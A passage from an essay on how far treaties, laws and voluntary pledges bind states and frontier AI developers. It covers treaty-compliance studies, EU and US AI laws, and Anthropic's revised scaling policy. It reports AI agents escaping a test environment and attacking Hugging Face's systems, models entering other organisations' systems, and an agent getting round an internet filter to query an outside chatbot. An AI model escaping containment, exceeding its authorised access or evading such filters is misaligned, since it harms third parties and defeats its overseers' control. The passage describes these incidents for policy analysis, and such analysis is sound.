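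The protocol has not ended cheating either. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Air sampling revealed the breach even though the producers had concealed it, but this took several years. Breaches of most duties leave no comparable evidence that crosses borders and that anyone with the right instruments can measure.

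Governments could in principle attach private benefits to human rights as well. Hathaway and Shapiro's example is the Council of Europe, which can suspend or expel a member that defies the European Court of Human Rights. The Council expelled Russia in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and six months later Russia ceased to be a party to the European Convention. Russian prisoners could not take abuses committed after that date to the court. Expulsion thus punished the government partly by removing a protection from its victims. The same problem arises when other states withdraw recognition from a country because of its rulers.

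### Do human rights treaties change what states do?

Most human rights treaties have weak monitoring and no trade clause, so they are a good test of whether a promise alone makes a difference. The compliance rate is not enough to tell, because countries choose which treaties to sign. Suppose that sixty of a hundred countries do not torture, and exactly those sixty sign a treaty against torture. Compliance is perfect, but the treaty has changed nothing, because its members would not have tortured anyway. This selection problem can also make a treaty look harmful. If governments that expect unrest sign a treaty to deflect criticism and then torture the protesters, the treaty will seem to have made matters worse.

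Hathaway's 2002 study covered 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in parliament. She first compared countries that had ratified the relevant treaties with those that had not. Parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights averaged 3.77 on a scale of civil liberties from 1 (best) to 7, against 4.66 for other countries. On a torture scale from 1 to 5, parties to the United Nations convention averaged 2.70, almost the same as the 2.76 for other countries. In the Americas, countries that had ratified the regional treaty against torture did worse than those that had not, averaging 3.26 against 2.96.

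These averages are open to the selection problem, so Hathaway then compared each country's rating with the one expected from its rating in the previous year and from circumstances such as its wealth, wars, population, level of democracy and dependence on aid. Across all countries, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better conduct, and several that seemed to be associated with worse conduct. Some of the links to worse conduct depended on how she did the analysis. The one for the Genocide Convention was statistically significant only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries, and the one for the Torture Convention only when she did not.

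The results were somewhat better among full democracies. Those that had ratified had better ratings than expected for genocide, women's representation and, under an optional protocol that lets individuals complain, civil liberties. They still had worse ratings for torture.

Hathaway's explanation is that a government that ratifies a treaty both takes on a legal duty and tells the world what it stands for. When few people check whether it complies, it can earn credit just for ratifying and use that credit to resist pressure for more demanding changes. Reputation works badly here because governments can gain it by promising, whether or not they comply. She did not claim to have proved that treaties cause abuse. Countries with worse records might be more inclined to ratify, or outsiders might learn more about violations in countries that have ratified. She also allowed that treaties could help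 in the long run by giving activists a public commitment to quote.

Most states did not sign the Torture Convention merely because they already complied with it, which rules out the simplest version of the selection problem. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 81 per cent of states were violating the convention in the year they ratified it. In an average year between 1987 and 2004, 83 per cent violated it, and 42 per cent did so systematically. Many states seem to have signed because they expected to go unpunished for violations, or because they hoped to improve.

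The political scientist Beth Simmons reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Using statistics and case studies, she found that ratification leads to better practices on average. She accepts that some governments ratify as a gamble, expecting little pressure to comply, but denies that this is typical. She tried to account for selection by modelling why countries ratify, partly using factors that affect ratification but should not directly affect, say, torture. One such factor is how difficult a country's constitution makes it to approve a treaty. If countries that ratify because of these factors also improve, the treaty probably contributed. This inference depends on the factors not affecting torture in other ways, but a constitution that makes treaties hard to approve may also shape courts and police.

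Simmons also looked at enforcement by a state's own people, who have good reason to punish it for mistreating them, while other governments seldom do. A treaty can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers something to cite in court and help campaigners persuade others that their demands are legitimate. On this account, treaties should matter most in countries that are partly democratic or becoming so. People in an established democracy usually have good protection already, so a treaty adds little. Under a harsh dictatorship, people may have no chance of winning in court and may be killed for organising a protest.

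The dispute is therefore narrower than the two results suggest. Hathaway asked mainly about countries as a whole and found little or no improvement. Simmons found the clearest gains where people have both a reason to use a treaty and some freedom to do so, and an average over all countries can easily hide those gains. They disagree more directly about how to separate the effects of a treaty from the reasons for joining it. Simmons has the better method for this, since controlling for last year's rating cannot show what a new government was planning when it signed. But neither could assign treaties to countries at random, and both depended on reports of abuses that governments try to hide. Inspectors who look harder at a country because it has signed will find more abuses, even if its police have started to behave better.

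*Justice Lost* examines the states most in need of reform, those whose governments violate human rights or allow others to do so. It notes that the hopeful studies had found improvement mainly in countries that were already democratic or becoming so. This is to be expected if treaties work through local lawyers, judges and campaigners, because a government that has jailed them can sign a treaty without facing their pressure to comply.

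## Which authorities can bind frontier AI developers now?

A company that trains AI models can seldom ignore its legal duties, because it doesn't control the courts of the country where it works. By contrast, a government can ignore the treaties it signs if it has jailed its country's judges and campaigners.

However, developers have no common authority. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, DeepSeek in Hangzhou and Mistral in Paris. Their situation is like that of the forty factories with unguarded presses if the factories were in several countries, some with strict laws and some with lax ones, and no inspector could cross a border. An owner whose parliament required guards would still have to worry about competitors abroad.

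A public laboratory's position is closer to that of a state, because when a government trains a frontier model itself, the developer and the authority over it are the same body.

### What the laws require

By December 2026 the European Union, China and several American states had laws on general-purpose AI models or on services that use them. The United Kingdom had no statute on frontier AI, so a British developer was subject to general law at home and to foreign laws where it sold abroad.

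| Law | Main duties | Who owes them | Enforcer and sanction | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content; for the riskiest models also testing, security and incident reports | Providers that place a model on the EU market | European Commission: up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; limits on market access | Providers anywhere that sell into the EU; its application before release is in dispute |
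| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models, internal use and serious incidents | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heavier duties need revenue above $500 million | Attorney General, through the courts: up to $1 million per violation | No limit by place of establishment; gives way to federal law |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish safety measures; report incidents promptly | Large frontier developers | Attorney General: up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones | Models developed, deployed or operating in New York |
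| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar reporting; yearly independent audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | State authorities, with the auditors' findings | Developers within the state's jurisdiction |
| China's interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Lawful training data, control of prohibited content; security assessment for services that may sway public opinion | Providers of services to the public in mainland China | Cyberspace Administration and other ministries: warnings, orders to correct, suspension | Public services in mainland China, including foreign ones, which the authorities can block |

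The EU's AI Act comes closest to what Parliament did for the factories. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. According to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers of these models must also try to make them misbehave in tests, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack.

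The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to its *Article 101* page, it may fine a provider for breaking the rules intentionally or negligently, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or failing to take a measure the Commission has requested. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers that sell in Europe are therefore subject to an official judge of breaches, which Hart found lacking among states.

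California leaves much more to the developer. SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the developer tests for and responds to such risks, but the law does not specify how safe a model must be. A developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework, but it can later weaken the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days.

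SB 53 requires every frontier developer, large or small, to publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, but its civil penalty applies only to large developers. A start-up with revenue of $100 million that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The legislature plainly intended to impose a duty on such companies, although Austin would have called it mere advice. A prosecutor might find a sanction in California's general law against unlawful business practices.

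The size of the fines also matters. Suppose a developer with worldwide turnover of $20 billion would lose $50 million by delaying a release to finish its safety tests. A single $1 million fine in California would not change its decision, even if it were certain to pay. The European maximum would be $600 million, enough to outweigh the loss if the developer thinks the chance of a full fine is above one in twelve. This comparison somewhat understates the deterrent in California, since one release can involve several violations and a lawsuit may damage a company more than the fine does.

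Other states are adding to California's law. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) describes a new unit that will enforce the RAISE Act, and argues that the laws of New York, California and Illinois together amount to a national standard for reporting. Illinois would go further by having outside auditors check whether companies comply, starting in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*. Two more California acts of 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the outside bodies that verify and audit AI systems.

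The federal government has authority over all American developers but has so far mostly declined to use it. Tam reports that it has preferred voluntary safeguards, and that bipartisan bills for audits, incident reports and shutdown mechanisms have not become law. It can also remove duties that states impose, since SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*, reports that the new task force absorbs the unit that sues states over their AI laws. Under its founding memorandum, which National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* summarises, the task force is also responsible for advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

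This could change in 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but they still think the states may move faster than Congress.

### The first attempts at enforcement

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI claims it learned of the attack only from Hugging Face. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic, another American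 developer, then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. By October the Commission had also confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents, in what Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the first test of the rules. Hardwareluxx reported that month that nobody had yet established a breach or imposed a sanction.

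It is unclear whether the AI Act covers these incidents. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, so some legal experts think it does not cover them. However, a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out and affects the European market.

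The official's reading would cover the worst cases, but it makes the duty depend on luck. Suppose two developers run equally careless tests, and one developer's agents attack a server in Europe while the other's happen to find nothing worth attacking. Both developers took the same risk with other people's computers, but the rules would apply only to the first, and only after the attack. The Commission might do better to argue that a developer that cannot contain its experimental models probably has poor security around the ones it sells, which the Act does cover.

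California relied on older law. Its Attorney General served OpenAI with a subpoena in September, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit rests on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The Attorney General wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

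Public nuisance has an advantage over the newer laws here because it does not depend on how much computing a model took to train or whether anybody has released it. SB 53 fits the attack awkwardly. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk materialising, and the fourth involves a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this. But a nuisance suit comes after the harm, and a judge must then work out what a careful developer would have done. Developers would have to infer their duties from earlier verdicts, as the factory owners would have if no law had required a steel cage.

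Other states have also used general consumer law, including laws against deceiving the public. At least eight have sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. Under these laws, states can use a company's public promises as evidence against it, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. That is sensible legal advice, but it might lead a cautious company to promise less.

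Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, reports that four nonprofits have sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to freeze frontier development. A court order granting the freeze would stop all five companies at once, so none would lose ground to the others, but it would not bind DeepSeek or Mistral.

### OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral

OpenAI has duties at every stage, though few would stop it from doing anything. It doesn't need permission to train a model. Once it starts a training run that will exceed California's threshold, it counts as a frontier developer, and its framework has to cover the model. If it plans to sell the model in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the lower European threshold, which may be before training ends.

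California's SB 53 requires OpenAI to manage catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. The company must send the state a summary of its risk assessments, normally every three months. California keeps these summaries confidential, which protects trade secrets but gives rivals no assurance about what OpenAI is doing.

A developer that sells a model in Europe must follow the full European rules. In California, releasing a model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) counts as deployment, so OpenAI would have to publish a report on the model's risks. According to Arab48, a free licence can exempt a provider from some paperwork in Europe, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

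**DeepSeek** has duties in China mainly when it offers a service to the Chinese public. The 2023 generative AI measures do not apply to a company that develops, trains or uses a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. General Chinese law still applies, and the government can also influence a company informally.

SB 53, read literally, applies to any "person" who trains a large enough model, in Hangzhou as much as in San Francisco. In practice a Californian court has little hold over a company whose staff, computers and bank accounts are in China. DeepSeek may also fall below the threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is six operations for each active parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives

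6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

This is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the Californian one, although V3 competed with leading American models of its time. Later models may have taken much more. Still, a threshold based on computing puts lighter duties on developers who train more efficiently, even though efficiency does not make a model less dangerous. European law partly corrects for this by letting the European Commission designate further models as posing systemic risk because of what they can do, how many people use them or which tools they can operate. California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change its definitions.

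The European rules apply to DeepSeek when it serves customers in the EU, and Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received requests for information. If DeepSeek ignored a fine, the Commission might find little to seize in Europe, but it could still keep DeepSeek's service off the market. Released weights are much harder to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights and run the model on their own machines.

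The United States can also influence Chinese developers by limiting the chips they can buy. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. These limits bind the chip sellers. They can slow DeepSeek's training runs, but they don't require DeepSeek to test the resulting models.

**Mistral** is the easiest of the three for the European Commission to hold to account because its head office and much of its property are in the EU. It has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which providers can use to show that they comply. When Mistral releases the weights of a smaller model, it may be exempt from some documentation requirements, but it still needs a copyright policy and a summary of its training data.

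However, the AI Act barely regulates what Mistral does with a model before release. Its recitals suggest that the duties do not apply to a model used only for internal work that is not essential to a product for others and does not affect people's rights. So Mistral could run a dangerous model internally without filing the regular reports that OpenAI owes to California, unless Mistral also crossed California's thresholds for computing and revenue. Abroad, Mistral has to follow local rules. A public chatbot in China would need to satisfy the Chinese measures, and one in New York could bring Mistral under the RAISE Act.

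### How far market access extends a law

The EU has authority over OpenAI because it made compliance a condition of selling to its roughly 450 million people, not because OpenAI consented or the United States granted it. The Montreal Protocol's trade clause worked similarly, except that many governments had agreed on its condition, whereas the EU sets this one alone.

If a developer makes a profit of €400 million a year in the EU and the tests that European law requires cost €50 million, it will run the tests. Because it trains one model for the whole world, customers in Brazil and India also benefit from the tests, even though their governments never required them. The rule also gives the developer some assurance, since every rival that sells in Europe has to bear similar costs.

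If compliance means holding the model back everywhere for three months, at a cost of €1 billion, the developer may prefer to leave Europe, at least for that year. More often, it can release the model immediately elsewhere and later in Europe. Meta did something like this in 2024, when it withheld image-capable versions of its Llama models from the EU and blamed the regulatory environment. A law that depends on market access therefore works best when the market is large, compliance is cheap and the developer cannot easily make a separate product for that market. A requirement to test for dangerous abilities usually meets the last condition, but a requirement to delay release does not.

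The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, has said that competitive pressure may lead companies to release inadequately tested products, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Market rules can reduce that pressure among companies that sell in the same place, but they give regulators no power over a developer that doesn't seek customers there, such as a military laboratory. The AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and SB 53 excludes risks from the American government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

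Market rules also barely cover a company that keeps its best model to itself. This gap is becoming more serious as developers use AI to build AI. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes fears of "recursive self-improvement", in which a model trains a more powerful successor without human help. This could happen entirely inside one company before it sold anything. A report for California's governor therefore recommends giving the state power to cap such work and order an emergency shutdown. A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would treat recursive self-improvement as a new category of catastrophic risk. Neither proposal was law by late November 2026, and even a shutdown order from California would apply only to developers within the state's jurisdiction.

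### Do companies have duties that no state enforces?

A developer may fall outside any law that requires it to be careful, either because its government has no such law or because it uses its model only internally. The United Nations has a standard for companies in roughly this position, the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the political scientist John Ruggie developed and the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. The principles restate the duty of states to protect people from abuses by companies, give companies their own responsibility to respect human rights, and call for remedies when abuses occur.

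To respect human rights in this sense, a company must avoid infringing them and deal with any harm it is involved in. It should investigate how its work might affect people's rights, act on what it finds, check whether this worked and tell the public about it. If a police force wants to use a developer's model to identify people at protests, the developer should find out what happens to the people the police identify. If the police torture them, the developer should refuse the contract, even if the sale would be legal.

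The Guiding Principles apply to every company, regardless of its size, where it operates, or whether its government meets its own obligations. They are thus meant to cover all developers, which no statute does. But they create no new obligations in international law, and no court hears complaints under them. Ruggie used the word "responsibility" for companies and reserved "duty" for states.

Many lawyers and philosophers would say he was right to do so, because human rights duties belong to states. States signed the treaties, and a state that abuses people wrongs them in a special way. A man beaten by a robber can go to the police, but if the police beat him, his attackers are the people who should protect him. On this view, a company whose agents break into a hospital's computers may commit a crime or owe compensation, but the patients' human rights claim is against the government that let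 it happen. Some also worry that governments will do less if they can say the duty falls on companies. Meckled-Garcia's point about capacity also supports the objection.

These are good reasons not to give companies all the duties of states. No developer owes every citizen a job or an education. But these reasons hardly affect the duty not to do grave harm, which bound Alder even though it was only a dye works. A developer has decisive reason not to release a model that it knows will help people make a deadly pathogen. Whether we call this a human rights duty or an ordinary moral one makes little practical difference to the victims.

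Companies have a weaker defence than states against demanding duties in one respect. Rawls kept the list of human rights short partly because he valued the self-determination of peoples, and a company is not a people. Outsiders who tell it how to test its models do not override a society's choice of how to live. Its government might still object, as Beijing could if Brussels tried to direct DeepSeek's work in Hangzhou. Beijing would then be disputing who may enforce the duty, and DeepSeek would still have it.

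Morality alone cannot supply an exact standard of care for frontier AI developers, just as it could not for the dams that held back the arsenic. But the people at risk from frontier AI may live in any country, and they include many whom no developer has asked whether they accept the risk. Each developer decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable where no law sets one.

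## Do AI developers keep safety commitments that nobody can enforce?

Frontier AI developers can promise to keep risk within an acceptable level even where no law sets one. Since 2023 the leading companies have made many such promises, some to governments and some in their own policies. Most carried no penalty for breach when the companies made them, so how well the companies have kept them is some evidence of whether actors meet duties that nobody enforces.

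### What the companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight safety commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have testers attack their models to find dangers, to protect the models' weights from theft, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. The first version covered only models more powerful than any on the market, so models that only matched existing ones were exempt. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor whether the companies kept their commitments.

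Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, went further at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Keeping this promise could mean giving up a model while rivals sell theirs. But each company sets its own thresholds, so one might refuse to release a model that helps a chemistry graduate make nerve gas, while another refuses only if the model could help somebody with no training, and both would be keeping the promise.

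The companies also promised in Seoul to publish their safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not done so. That is a high failure rate for a promise that is easy to keep and that anyone can check.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and who in the company is responsible for them. The scores were low, though the researchers note that this may be natural in a field much younger than aviation or nuclear power. They also found much of the wording too vague to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. This weakens reputational pressure, because a company's reputation is unlikely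 to suffer from a breach that nobody can identify.

The newest promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* lists its four layers: each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and put a board committee in charge of the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how.

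Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, and that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". He may be right, since a promise can give a company decisive reason to act even if nobody will punish a breach. However, the companies promised very little about how safe their models would be. They must fix the problems their auditors find, but none of the four layers obliges them to hold back a model until they have done so. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

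### How sixteen companies scored

Wang and colleagues have checked most systematically whether companies keep such promises. They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave each of the sixteen companies one point for every indicator it had publicly shown it met. For instance, a company earned the point for empowering its safety staff if it named a trust and safety team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers used only evidence that the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of them separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator, agreed on 76 per cent, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

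The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten companies averaged 41.

The scores for individual commitments varied even more. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Eleven companies got no points for protecting their models' weights, and the average score for that commitment was about 17 per cent.

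A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and describing defences in detail may help thieves. High scores are also weak evidence that commitments were kept. Several companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and pictures because their models produced neither. Meta got its point for protecting children because it had a partnership with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

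The selection problem that affects studies of human rights treaties also applies here. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, while those that signed two months later averaged 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, much of the compliance would have happened without any promise.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

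Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, the first framework of its kind from an AI company. Its commitments were conditional. For example, if a model became able to help people make biological weapons, the company would have to put stricter safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's safeguards fell behind its models.

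For a time the policy seems to have worked as intended. Anthropic (2026) says it pushed the company to build filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and the company activated them for the relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version. But Anthropic also says it could introduce these safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so their introduction doesn't show what the company would do if a promise became expensive to keep.

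Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause in Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, and gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous either. Slower laboratory trials did not settle the question, and more powerful models had arrived by the time they finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act once models crossed the thresholds, but American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, no single company could provide some of the safeguards that future models would need, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

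The main justification behind these reasons, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, is that if Anthropic stopped while rivals continued, less careful developers would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. A more awkward reason they report is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger a pause.

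Anthropic still commits to its existing safeguards whatever its competitors do. It now describes many of the stronger safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It also promises a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals. It will publicly grade itself on these goals, but they are not "hard commitments".

The old pledge had an exception. From its second version, the policy said that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the danger and press the American government to act. Williams and Freund therefore see the change partly as one of starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and relax them if others did not match them, but now starts with weaker ones and strengthens them if others do the same or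 if it has a clear lead.

When there is no enforcer, the outcome depends heavily on where developers start. If two evenly matched developers both followed the old policy, each would keep the strict safeguards, because neither would see the other abandon them. If both follow the new one, each can wait indefinitely for the other to act first. As a partial remedy, Anthropic promises in the new policy to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards that are more effective than its own and comparable in cost, so another company could prompt Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards by adopting better ones first.

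*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary, credits Anthropic for announcing the policy change in advance rather than quietly breaking the policy later. But it argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and so made future agreements between AI companies, and between companies and governments, harder to reach. It adds that the old policy's exception applied when a rival was reaching a dangerous threshold without proper safeguards, whereas Anthropic is now prepared to reach that threshold first.

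Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had expected some people to be upset. On the day of the release, he wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepted that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". One critic commented on the post that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times and had invited the critic to hold the company to it. Another said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in this, but was surprised at how few specific examples he had seen.

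The disagreement is about whether Anthropic had made a promise to the public or only to itself. Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only is not bound", because anyone who can bind himself can also release himself. Anthropic was free to change the policy if it was an internal rule published for information, but it needed a better reason than having changed its mind if the policy was a promise to the public. The critics have the stronger case on this point, since Williams and Freund quote an earlier version in which Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment".

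It is less clear whether the excuse is good enough. Hobbes would not have accepted competition as an excuse, because Anthropic already knew about its competitors when it published the policy in 2023. But Anthropic did learn later how poorly the tests worked and how little the US government would do. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first. They had already thought a pause unlikely, though, and they decided that being honest was better than keeping a commitment the company would not have followed. They still worry that other companies will use the change to justify weakening their own policies.

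### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both it and OpenAI stopped some of their training, although no law required them to.

In August, OpenAI announced that after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it had suspended for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 3 September it began releasing a new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic, which had found its own models inside other organisations' systems, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

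OpenAI's next pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got round a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

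OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, which left the company to decide when it had met its own condition. It has since given outsiders a limited view of that work, agreeing in November to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run to date.

These pauses show that a developer can stop for a while even in a race, but it is harder to tell why these two did. Neither was legally compelled to pause, but a company whose agents break into other people's computers can expect lawsuits and investigations. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a poor product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. And the pauses followed incidents, some of them public, so they tell us little about whether a company would stop for a danger that only its own staff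 knew about and that would mainly affect other people.

The companies' announcements may also be too flattering. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's Attorney General describes the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control at OpenAI. If he is right, most of them led to no announced pause.

### Evaluators inside the companies

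On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge that day.

Outsiders used to test mostly finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Outsiders who see only the model also cannot judge the many risks that depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model.

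More than a hundred researchers and others set out minimum conditions in an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026): evaluators should control what they publish and disclose the limits of their access, and no AI company should own them or have other significant business with them. Anthropic's first choice did not meet the last condition. It named the consultancy Accenture, which it would pay for the work and already had as a partner in a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

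Its second arrangement comes much closer to what Amodei promised. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about matters such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

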